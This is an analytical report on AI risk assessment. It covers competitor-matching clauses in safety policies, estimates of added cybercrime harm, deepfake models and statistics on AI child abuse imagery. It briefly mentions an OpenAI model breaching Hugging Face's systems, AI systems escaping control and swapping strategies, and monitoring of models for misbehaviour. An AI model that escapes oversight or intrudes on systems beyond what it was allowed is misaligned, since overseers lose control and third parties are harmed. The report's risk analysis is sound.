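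### Accidents and the number of users

Even if all three conditions held, matching a rival could still increase accidents. The argument about substitutes works for misuse because attackers look for a model that will help them, but people harmed by accident did not seek out an unsafe model.

Suppose a company's chatbot has 200 million users and gives health advice that seriously harms one user in a million each year. A rival's chatbot harms three in a million. If the company weakens its safeguards to match, the number of its users harmed each year rises from 200 to 600. The rival's higher rate does not offset the additional 400 cases. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice, assistance with suicide and harm to mental health as examples of such risks, which apply to closed services as well as open models.

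Whether a completely new model increases accidents depends on what its users were using before. Accidents need not increase if all of them switched from an equally unsafe product, but they do increase if the model attracts people who used something safer or had not used AI at all.

The risk of losing control of an AI system also tends to grow with the number of unsafe systems, as in the earlier example of two models with a 1% chance of escape. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, which would make their combined risk greater than the sum of their separate risks. This is speculative, but it counts against the claim that a second unsafe system adds no risk.

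Williams and colleagues compare the companies' reasoning to an airline asking a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. The request would be absurd because passengers on one airline are no safer because another has a worse record. The analogy is therefore good for accidents, but it is weaker for misuse, since a terrorist refused by one AI company can turn to another.

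Their asbestos analogy is closer to AI misuse because several parties contribute to the same harm. It supports the companies' factual claim only when at least two other mine owners are already careless. If only one is careless, a second owner who copies the first causes the cancer, since exposure at two mines is enough. AI misuse may work differently, since one unprotected model can be enough for an attack.

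A comparison with biological research is more favourable to the companies. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may regard the additional risk from another laboratory as fairly low compared with work on a new pathogen. This is reasonable if the worry is that someone will learn how to make the virus, but less so if the worry is a leak, because each additional laboratory is another place where one can happen. Such laboratories are also strictly regulated, unlike most AI developers.

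### The race to the bottom

If companies are allowed to match their least careful competitor, that competitor effectively sets the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and warn that one company's decision could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at about the same time. Anterola and colleagues see a similar danger in the thresholds that trigger safeguards. Companies define these thresholds differently and outsiders can't easily check them, so a company can adopt a weaker one while appearing to keep the same commitments as its competitors. Those competitors then come under pressure to follow.

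If companies matched each other exactly, their safeguards would fall to the level of the weakest and no further, but errors can push them lower. Suppose one company blocks 80% of dangerous requests and another blocks 95%, and each underestimates the other's safeguards by 5 percentage points. The stricter company drops to 75%, believing that this matches its rival. The rival then estimates this at 70% and drops to that level. After two more adjustments they are at 65% and 60%, although neither intended to be worse than the other.

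OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival would stop this decline if the safety margin were larger than the error. With a margin of 2 points and an error of 5, standards would still fall by 3 points at each step. This is why it matters that OpenAI requires the facts to be confirmed rigorously and promises to share supporting information, which gives others a chance to find mistakes. Even if OpenAI applied the rule perfectly, the rule would allow it to move from very strong safeguards to ones only slightly better than the worst.

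A race of this kind isn't inevitable. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company that removes a safeguard after recognising the danger may find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Companies also strengthen safeguards in response to their own failures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused some training for two weeks and tightened monitoring and security after one of its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

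### The case for taking rivals into account

Safeguards take money, computing power and time, and a company can reasonably object to one that changes no outcome. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and internal use takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. This monitoring mainly guards against misbehaviour by the models themselves, so the estimate does not cover preventing misuse by customers, but it shows that safeguards can require substantial resources. A company might reduce risk more by using those resources elsewhere.

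The argument is most convincing for security against theft. If an equally capable model's weights are already public, a thief gains little by stealing a closed company's weights. Google DeepMind's clause about security covers this situation. The argument doesn't extend to all of a company's other safeguards, since users of its chatbot would still benefit from protection against accidents.

Anthropic's broader argument for its 2026 policy is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. This argument does not depend on matching a rival adding no risk. A company could add some risk and still argue that its research and influence on policy do more good than harm. That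 claim is hard to test and easy for a company to believe about itself, so the requirement to publish the analysis is important.

GovAI, the research centre that published the study of competitor clauses, worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it still prefers honesty about competitive constraints to promises that a company will not keep. It thinks the effect will depend on how Anthropic implements the policy and how competitors respond.

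## What does a small advantage to each of many attackers add up to?

Cybercrime is a good test of the aggregation objection because criminals make tens of millions of attempts a year, and most fail. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used their expected-harm formula, N × P × h, to estimate the combined effect of small gains for so many attackers.

The paper uses inputs chosen to illustrate its method, so its results show how the arithmetic works and which assumptions matter most, not how much harm AI causes. It warns against using those inputs in release decisions without independent validation.

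### Ten kinds of attack

The calculation starts from the baseline of about $500 billion a year, which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated in 2026. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and global spending on cybersecurity. The figure includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, in about 860,000 complaints. Anterola and colleagues treat reported losses as a lower bound.

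They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. They then asked what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, would add if it were available through an ordinary public API. Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 tries. No model from before 2026 had completed it.

| Kind of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Success rate without AI | Harm per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm per year |
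|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller businesses | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
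| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended targets through unknown flaws | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | 5% | 1% | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | 5% | 1% | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| Attacks on a whole country | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | 2% | 0.1% | under $0.01 billion |

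The added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year, or 13.6% of the baseline. The first four kinds of attack, which need the least skill and which criminals attempt most often, account for $49.65 billion of it. The extra attempts in the last four rows succeed less often than existing ones, on the assumption that AI draws less skilled people into difficult attacks that most of them fail to complete.

Anterola and colleagues fitted the numbers in the ten rows to a total of $500 billion instead of estimating each row from its own evidence, so the large share of low-skill attacks is not a finding. The two large-company rows are also unreliable because their 60% success rate comes from the simulated network, while multiplying together estimated success rates for the individual steps of such an attack gives 8.4%. At that rate, the two rows would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

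All the results also scale with the baseline cost of cybercrime. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the added harm is $13.6 billion, and if it costs $1 trillion, the added harm is $135.8 billion. The calculation doubles every figure for open weights, using an assumed exposure factor.

### A gain of two percentage points

In phishing, a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password and then takes over the account. Without AI, 80 million attempts with a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success cause $80 billion of harm a year. AI adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of those succeed:

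16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

This calculation gives the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, so people who were already phishing gain nothing from AI. That is hard to believe of a tool that writes more convincing messages, since existing criminals have every reason to use it too. If they gain the same two percentage points, all 96 million attempts succeed 12% of the time:

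(96 million × 12% × $10,000) − (80 million × 10% × $10,000) = $35.2 billion

The additional $16 billion comes from raising the expected harm of each existing attempt from $1,000 to $1,200. Anterola and colleagues' general formula allows for this effect, but their total of $67.9 billion leaves it out. Six of the ten rows have a higher success rate with AI. If existing attackers also had the higher rate in all six, the total would rise to $164.4 billion.

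As in the earlier fraud example, a test could easily miss a gain this small. Researchers would need about 3,800 phishing attempts with AI and another 3,800 without it to detect the gain reliably. Such a trial is feasible because the messages are cheap to send, but nobody could stage thousands of realistic ransomware attacks.

The added harm also depends on the baseline. For weaker models, Anterola and colleagues give totals of $55.9 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 tries, and $49.9 billion for earlier models that never completed it. They assume that all these models help low-skill criminals equally. Against a post-AI baseline that includes GPT-5.5, a model like Mythos Preview would therefore add $12 billion, which includes none of the $49.65 billion from low-skill attacks.

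Legal definitions of catastrophe can miss the same harm. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, counts property damage as catastrophic if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage. If successful phishing attacks caused $10,000 in losses each, 100,000 of them would have to count as one incident to reach that level.

### Asking experts for the inputs

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to get better inputs by consulting specialists. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state stealing missile designs. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

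The researchers first used police reports, security companies' data and past cases to estimate the factors, assuming AI gave attackers no meaningful help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve particular problems from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each factor they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then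 drew values at random from the estimated ranges many thousands of times and multiplied them, which gave a range of possible annual losses for each scenario.

For the ransomware scenario without AI, the simple version of the calculation is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

If each of the four factors rose by 10%, annual harm would rise by 46%, to about $150 million.

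Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most in the amateur phishing one. All four factors contributed, and none was the main cause across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because attacking more often raises the risk of getting caught. Damage per success did contribute, which suggests that Anterola and colleagues left something out by holding it fixed.

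Expected harm fell in the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, but this is weak evidence that AI hinders such attackers. The simulated experts thought AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled teams, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages for reasons unrelated to AI.

The sizes of the increases are very uncertain. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. The simulated experts' estimates for that scenario gave annual losses anywhere from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The finding that AI increases harm in most scenarios is more credible than any estimate of how much, though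 it too rests on judgement rather than observed crimes.

The study also tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. Its best model solved about half of Cybench. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test as too easy to distinguish the leading models. When Murray and colleagues assumed that AI could solve every problem in both Cybench and BountyBench, expected harm was significantly higher than with the models of late 2025. Models had not reached that level, because BountyBench remained much harder.

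### What happened in autumn 2026

An advantage of numerical predictions is that people can check them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly losses show no such increase, the modellers know to revise the model. An increase of 13.6% is much harder to confirm when estimates of total losses range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Trends in the number of attacks are more informative.

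Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations prevent and respond to cyberattacks, expected AI mainly to increase the quantity of attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it said AI was unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), published by the news site The Record on 22 September, reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that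 experts had still not seen criminals exploit software flaws at a rate that matched the surge in discoveries.

Three weeks later the agency said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers had used automated hacking frameworks against organisations in several sectors. These programs let AI agents carry out attacks, but were designed for testing defences. The NCSC linked the lower cost of attacks to the wide availability of these frameworks, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

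The two November statements are compatible. The first compared the exploitation of software flaws with the number discovered, and the second was about AI-assisted attacks. Criminals could launch many more of these attacks without using the newly discovered flaws. The NCSC described something close to this. It said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their AI agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

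The aggregation objection predicts this pattern. An assessor who looked only for new capabilities would have found little to report, even though the number of AI-assisted attacks was rising. The statement is still much weaker evidence than a measurement of harm, because it reports "a marked rise" without giving an amount, covers only one country, and does not establish how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. The spread of hacking frameworks also contributed to the rise.

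### Better defences

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, block fraudulent messages and respond to break-ins. The $67.9 billion total doesn't include this effect, so Anterola and colleagues tested what would happen if better defences removed part of the harm that AI adds through the four kinds of low-skill attack. The total falls to $55.5 billion if defences remove a quarter of that harm, $43.1 billion if they remove half, and $30.7 billion if they remove three-quarters. If they remove all of it, about $18.25 billion remains from the other six kinds.

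They applied these reductions to low-skill attacks because they think defensive AI is most advanced there. Large technology companies can see patterns across many attacks that no individual attacker sees. The team relied on its own judgement for this and did not measure it.

The reductions may also understate what defenders can gain, because they apply only to the harm that AI adds, while a better email filter also stops ordinary phishing. The four low-skill kinds of attack cause $260 billion of harm a year in the baseline and $309.65 billion with AI. If defensive AI prevented 16% of the larger amount, harm from these attacks would return to its baseline level. Preventing 22% would offset the whole $67.9 billion. Preventing more than that would bring total harm below the baseline, which can't happen in a calculation that only reduces the added harm.

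Two adjustments reduce the estimated benefit to defenders. The $500 billion baseline includes spending on security, so money spent on stronger defences offsets part of the saving. An assessor should also exclude any protection that defenders could have obtained without the release, for instance from a model that was already available.

The main practical difficulty is installing fixes quickly enough. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix protects only those who install it. British government figures cited by Murray and colleagues suggest that criminals usually have a working attack within a week of a critical fix, because the fix reveals the flaw, while 10% of devices may remain unprotected after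 four months. More fixes can therefore give attackers more opportunities against organisations that are slow to update.

Martin reported that Dave Chismon, who is responsible for technical architecture at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Murray and colleagues also expect attackers to adopt AI faster, which is one reason they left improved defences out of their models. If both are right, harm could rise for a time even if defenders eventually gain more than attackers.

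### The supply of criminals and payments

Better tools lead to more crime only if enough people are willing to use them and can make money doing so. Some of the experts Murray and colleagues consulted thought the hardest part of entering the ransomware business was not technical. LockBit, a large ransomware group, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. A gang also needs a reputation, because victims take threats from a known name more seriously. Other experts expected newcomers, especially in countries with weak law enforcement, to manage without such a group by using old, freely available ransomware code.

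A gang's capacity is limited too. Murray and colleagues estimated that an attempted ransomware attack takes about five days of one person's work, so a gang of ten with six people working on attacks could make six attempts a week. They halved this number because they doubted that the gang could organise so many. If organisation is the limit, AI that halves the technical work will not double the number of attacks.

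This limit would matter less if AI ran the whole operation. Anterola and colleagues point out that the number of fully autonomous attacks could depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people take part. Their calculation assumes at most 20% more attempts, so it could greatly underestimate the increase in that case.

Criminals also need victims to pay. The experts noted that ransoms depend on what a victim can afford and whether company policy allows payment, and AI changes neither very much. Murray and colleagues assumed that only about 30% of technically successful attacks end in a payment. But this limits criminals' income more than it limits harm. In their ransomware example, the average successful attack costs the victim $815,000, of which $165,000 is ransom and $650,000 is the cost of recovery, including lost business. Each additional attack that yields no ransom would therefore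 still cause about four-fifths of the average harm.

Lower income per attack would eventually discourage some gangs, but AI also makes attacks cheaper, so a gang could earn less from each one and still find attacking worthwhile.

### New attacks or replacements

Some AI-assisted attacks will replace attacks that criminals would have made anyway. For phishing, the added harm depends heavily on how many are replacements. The table uses 80 million existing attempts, a rise in the success rate from 10% to 12% and harm of $10,000 per success throughout.

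| Who uses AI for phishing | Total attempts per year | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of existing attempts, with no new ones | 80 million | $3.2 billion |
| A tenth of existing attempts, plus 8 million new ones | 88 million | $11.2 billion |
| All existing attempts, with no new ones | 80 million | $16 billion |
| No existing attempts, but 16 million new ones | 96 million | $19.2 billion |
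| All existing attempts, plus 16 million new ones | 96 million | $35.2 billion |

The first and fourth rows both contain 16 million AI-assisted attempts. The added harm is six times larger in the fourth row because all of the attempts there are new.

Criminals may also switch from one kind of crime to another. The experts in the ransomware study suggested that some of the growth in attacks on smaller businesses could come from existing gangs changing targets. Such a switch reduces harm in one category and increases it in another, so total harm can rise or fall. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, an average phishing attempt causes $1,000 of expected harm and a ransomware attempt against a smaller business causes $110,000. A criminal who makes one ransomware attempt instead of 100 phishing attempts therefore increases expected harm by $10,000, despite making far fewer attacks.

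The categories overlap as well, because criminals use stolen passwords to launch ransomware attacks. Anterola and colleagues add the ten kinds of attack together as if they were separate, and recommend that later versions model the links between them. Without those links, the total can include the same loss twice, under both phishing and ransomware, or leave out the ransomware attacks that additional phishing makes possible.

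Investigators can't tell how much of the activity is new just by counting AI-assisted attacks. They would also need to know how many attacks of every kind take place, how often they succeed and what they cost. For example, if AI-assisted phishing grew while the total number of attempts stayed at 80 million, the added harm on these assumptions would be at most $16 billion, all of it from the higher success rate.

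## What do small, widespread harms from open generative models add up to?

Analysts can express cybercrime losses in money, but other harms from generative models have no common unit. These include sexual images of real people made without their consent, AI-made child sexual abuse material, scams with cloned voices, and large volumes of deceptive or low-quality content. These harms are low in severity by the standards of catastrophic risk because a single case does little damage to society as a whole, though it can be grave for the victim.

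In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, describes a woman it calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her when she was between three and eight, and images of the abuse spread online. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained free, downloadable models on those images to produce new scenes of abuse. In a 2017 survey of survivors that the IWF cites, nearly 70% said they constantly feared that someone who had seen their images would recognise them.

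The expected-harm formula can account for such cases only if the harm per success includes what happens to the victim. An assessor who counts only economic effects will put the harm per success near zero, and multiplying by a large number of images won't correct the mistake.

### Models that imitate real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted downloadable models that were each built to depict a particular person. Most were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that adjust an image model's output without changing its original weights. Someone can make one in about 15 minutes with 20 photographs and a good home computer.

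The researchers collected data on every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times in just over two years. The hundred most popular models accounted for less than a tenth of the downloads, so demand extended beyond a few film stars. Uploaders had tagged more than 1,000 models with "Instagram" or "Insta", and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The researchers also labelled a separate sample by hand and found about 2,000 models of real people, 96% of which depicted women.

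These are counts of models and downloads, not of images or victims. If one download in 1,000 led someone to share a sexual image, there would be about 15,000 such images, and if one in ten did, about 1.5 million. Some users want only harmless pictures. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but uploaders have a reason to hide a sexual purpose because Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people. The counts also leave out privately shared models.

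Surveys come closer to measuring how many people are affected. Hawkins and colleagues cite findings that 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and that 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. The American figure doesn't measure how many students were victims, because a whole school can hear about the same case.

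### Child sexual abuse material

In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that they judged to be realistic child sexual abuse. The growth rate for that year depends on whether one counts items or reports. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a 14% rise in items, which implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) uses reports to the charity, each of which can contain many items, and gives a rise of 154%.

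| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| AI still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | about −35% |

The number of still images then rose again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reported that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The charity's data page, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, gives the slightly higher 2025 figure in the table. By either figure, analysts found AI images almost three times as fast as in the year before.

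AI-generated material is still a small part of the total. It made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, and about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. But analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other videos.

The true amount of AI-generated child sexual abuse material is probably much larger than yearly totals show, because offenders also make and exchange it offline and through encrypted services. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) note in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the Internet Watch Foundation found more than 20,000 suspected AI images on a single dark-web forum in one month. A yearly total therefore depends partly on where analysts look and for how long. It also doesn't show how many children are affected, since offenders sometimes make large sets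 of images of the same child.

Another measure comes from Report Remove, a confidential service that British under-18s can ask to take down sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports included images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). These figures rely on the child's judgement and include images edited without AI.

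### Voice fraud and deceptive content

The data on fraud and deception are weaker. Bengio and colleagues write that the misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious it is remain limited. Individual cases prove that criminals clone voices, but not how often they do so or how much money they take. A victim may not know whether the caller's voice was AI-generated or a human imitation. The loss may also already be included in cybercrime totals, so adding a separate figure for voice fraud could count it twice.

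The harm from floods of synthetic content is even harder to measure because much of it doesn't come from any particular item. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of abuse came from an AI model. The claim becomes more believable as synthetic video improves, even if nobody has faked anything in the offender's case. Every developer of a realistic video model contributes a little to this problem, which a count of fake videos would not measure.

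### How much comes from open models

The Civitai count can't show what share of sexual deepfakes comes from open models, because it includes only models built on open ones. It leaves out hosted "nudify" apps and chatbots, which people also use to make such images.

The IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who make child abuse material, because the systems run offline and unmonitored. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use cloud services, for fear that the police will trace them. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models on offer, including some that imitated known victims. This is good evidence of what secretive, organised offenders prefer, but weaker evidence of what a teenager uses to make a fake nude of a classmate. The IWF doesn't give the percentage of images made with open models, which would be hard to measure because offenders can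 strip out the data that identify the model behind an image.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the arrival of open-source image models in 2021–2022 as a "significant step-change" that spread misuse to people without technical skill. This historical evidence supports a judgement about open image models as a group, but an assessor can't use it to determine how much harm to assign to one of them.

### A case where marginal risk was high

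Marginal analysis can detect harms of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk in sexual images of real people, even though the baseline was already bad. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But developers of closed models could at least filter requests, and people had already used open models to make such images of real victims.

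Kapoor and colleagues judged the evidence on biological weapons to be much weaker. They pointed out that the same information was already available on the internet, and they doubted that a lack of information was the main obstacle to an attack.

The judgement about biological weapons is dated. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. The contrast also partly reflects the kind of evidence available. Common harms produce victims and records within months, but there are no such records for a weapon that nobody has built yet, even if one is likely.

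### How these harms get past release reviews

Small, widespread harms are overlooked partly because reviews look for catastrophes. The harm from an image of one person won't come near a threshold such as the $1 billion per incident in California's SB 53. Attention has also narrowed. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and drops topics that the 2025 edition covered, such as privacy and bias, though it still covers scams and intimate imagery. Bengio and colleagues mean it to complement broader studies.

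A second reason is that a new image model may seem to add little to those already public. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads to Civitai of models that imitate celebrities jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released its image model Flux. In December 2024 users added almost 2,400, nearly twice the monthly average since the site opened. An assessor using a post-AI baseline might have expected little change from Flux, because Stable Diffusion, an older family of open models, could already imitate real people. But Flux produced better images and was cheap to customise.

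Other figures from the study also suggest that Flux added to the problem. The effect looks even larger in these figures, but they don't show its actual size. Among the Civitai models that the researchers examined by hand, 35% of those based on Flux imitated real people, compared with 11% of those based on Stable Diffusion. Users downloaded the Flux deepfake models almost as many times in about five months as they had downloaded the Stable Diffusion ones in total. However, the researchers found these models by searching for the family's name in the title. They identified only 799 Stable Diffusion deepfakes on a site with more than 34,000 celebrity models, so the search probably missed many older ones. Some people who used Flux would have used Stable Diffusion if Flux had not existed.

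The harms also fall on scattered people who have little power over the developer. A woman whose face a model can reproduce has to discover this, find out who hosts the model and ask for its removal. She may have to repeat this for every copy, and the developer's accounts don't include the time and effort she spends.

Finally, counts of these harms arrive late. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024, so a reviewer at the end of that year could reasonably have treated video as a minor problem. In 2025 it found 3,443. Hawkins and colleagues published their results in 2025, months after the weights of Flux had become public and could no longer be recalled.

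### From many small harms to systemic damage

Some researchers think such harms could do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. On the "decisive" route, an extremely powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust until some further event causes an irreversible collapse of society.

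If harms only add up, a million cases do a million times as much damage as one. Kasirzadeh argues that harms can also interact. A disturbance in one part of society spreads to others and grows through feedback. Each disruption leaves society less able to cope with the next until, beyond some threshold, the damage no longer corrects itself.

Such a threshold can arise at a hotline for abuse images. Suppose its staff can check 1,000 images a day and receive 900. If the number rises by 10%, they receive 990 and still keep up. If it rises by another 10%, they receive 1,089 and fall behind by 89 a day, or more than 32,000 a year. The two increases are about the same size, but only the second creates a backlog that delays reports about real children.

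Kapoor and colleagues raised this possibility when they warned that AI-made abuse material might overwhelm the police. The IWF's figures don't show this happening at the IWF, since AI accounted for only 1% of the abuse images it recorded in 2025. But AI images may take longer to assess, because analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only by recognising the victim and knowing that the scene never took place.

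The step from an overloaded hotline to the collapse of civilisation is far larger. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and eroding rights have already weakened society. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

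The story explains how different harms might reinforce one another, but many of its harms aren't small. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. It therefore gives little support to the claim that minor harms could accumulate until society is vulnerable to a modest shock.

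Kasirzadeh replies to two objections. The first is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how a shock can spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse because most economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations.

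The paper leaves open where the thresholds lie and how researchers could validate a model of the feedback. Until someone does that work, nobody can say how many deepfakes or scams would bring a society close to breakdown. The evidence better supports the narrower worry that particular institutions, such as hotlines and courts, could struggle. The case for adding up diffuse harms doesn't depend on the existential claim, because thousands of gravely harmed people matter even if society remains stable.

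### Adding up the benefits

Defenders of open release can reply that small benefits also add up. Hawkins and colleagues list uses of image models in architecture, animation, education and advertising. On Hugging Face, the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion were together downloaded about 5 million times a month. If each download were worth $1 to the user, the benefit would be $60 million a year, though no single user would notice much difference.

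Most downloads are also for something other than imitating real people. Among the models examined on Civitai, deepfakes accounted for 8.5% of Stable Diffusion downloads and 21% of Flux downloads. On Hugging Face the shares were 0.05% and 3.3%. These percentages don't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because one malicious download can do more harm than many harmless ones do good. But an assessor who added up only the harms would leave out most of what people do with the models.

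Harms and benefits have to be measured against the same baseline. If an assessor counts only the harm Flux adds over Stable Diffusion, they must also count only the benefits it adds, such as better pictures or cheaper customisation. A developer can't credit one new model with the whole value of AI illustration while counting only the small harm it adds.

Even a correct total leaves out who gains and who loses. Illustrators save time, while the women in the images get nothing in return. A government that simply subtracts harms from benefits assumes that many small conveniences can make up for a grave violation of someone else. People who reject that assumption can accept every figure and still object to the release. The disagreement matters less in practice if someone can protect the victims without much inconvenience to other users.

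### Acting on hosts, apps and payments

A related reply is that the developer of the original model may be the wrong target. A single abusive image can involve the company that trained the model, the person who customised it, the site that hosted the result and the user who wrote the request. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was not feasible to stop general image models from spreading, since many can run on a phone or laptop. But they thought a crackdown on distributing models tailored to sexual abuse was feasible and justified.

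Civitai's record suggests that a host can limit harmful models. The site bans photorealistic depictions of minors, has reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and removes 5 to 10 models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. But models of celebrities, which used the same technology, flourished because Civitai did not clearly forbid models of adults who hadn't consented.

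Hosts could also focus on the most active uploaders. About half of the 2,804 people who uploaded celebrity models shared only one. The other half uploaded 96% of the models, including one person who uploaded 975. Banning prolific uploaders would therefore remove much of the supply, at least until they opened new accounts. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person.

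British law now forbids people to adapt models for making child abuse material or to distribute models adapted this way, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). The ban leaves general image models legal.

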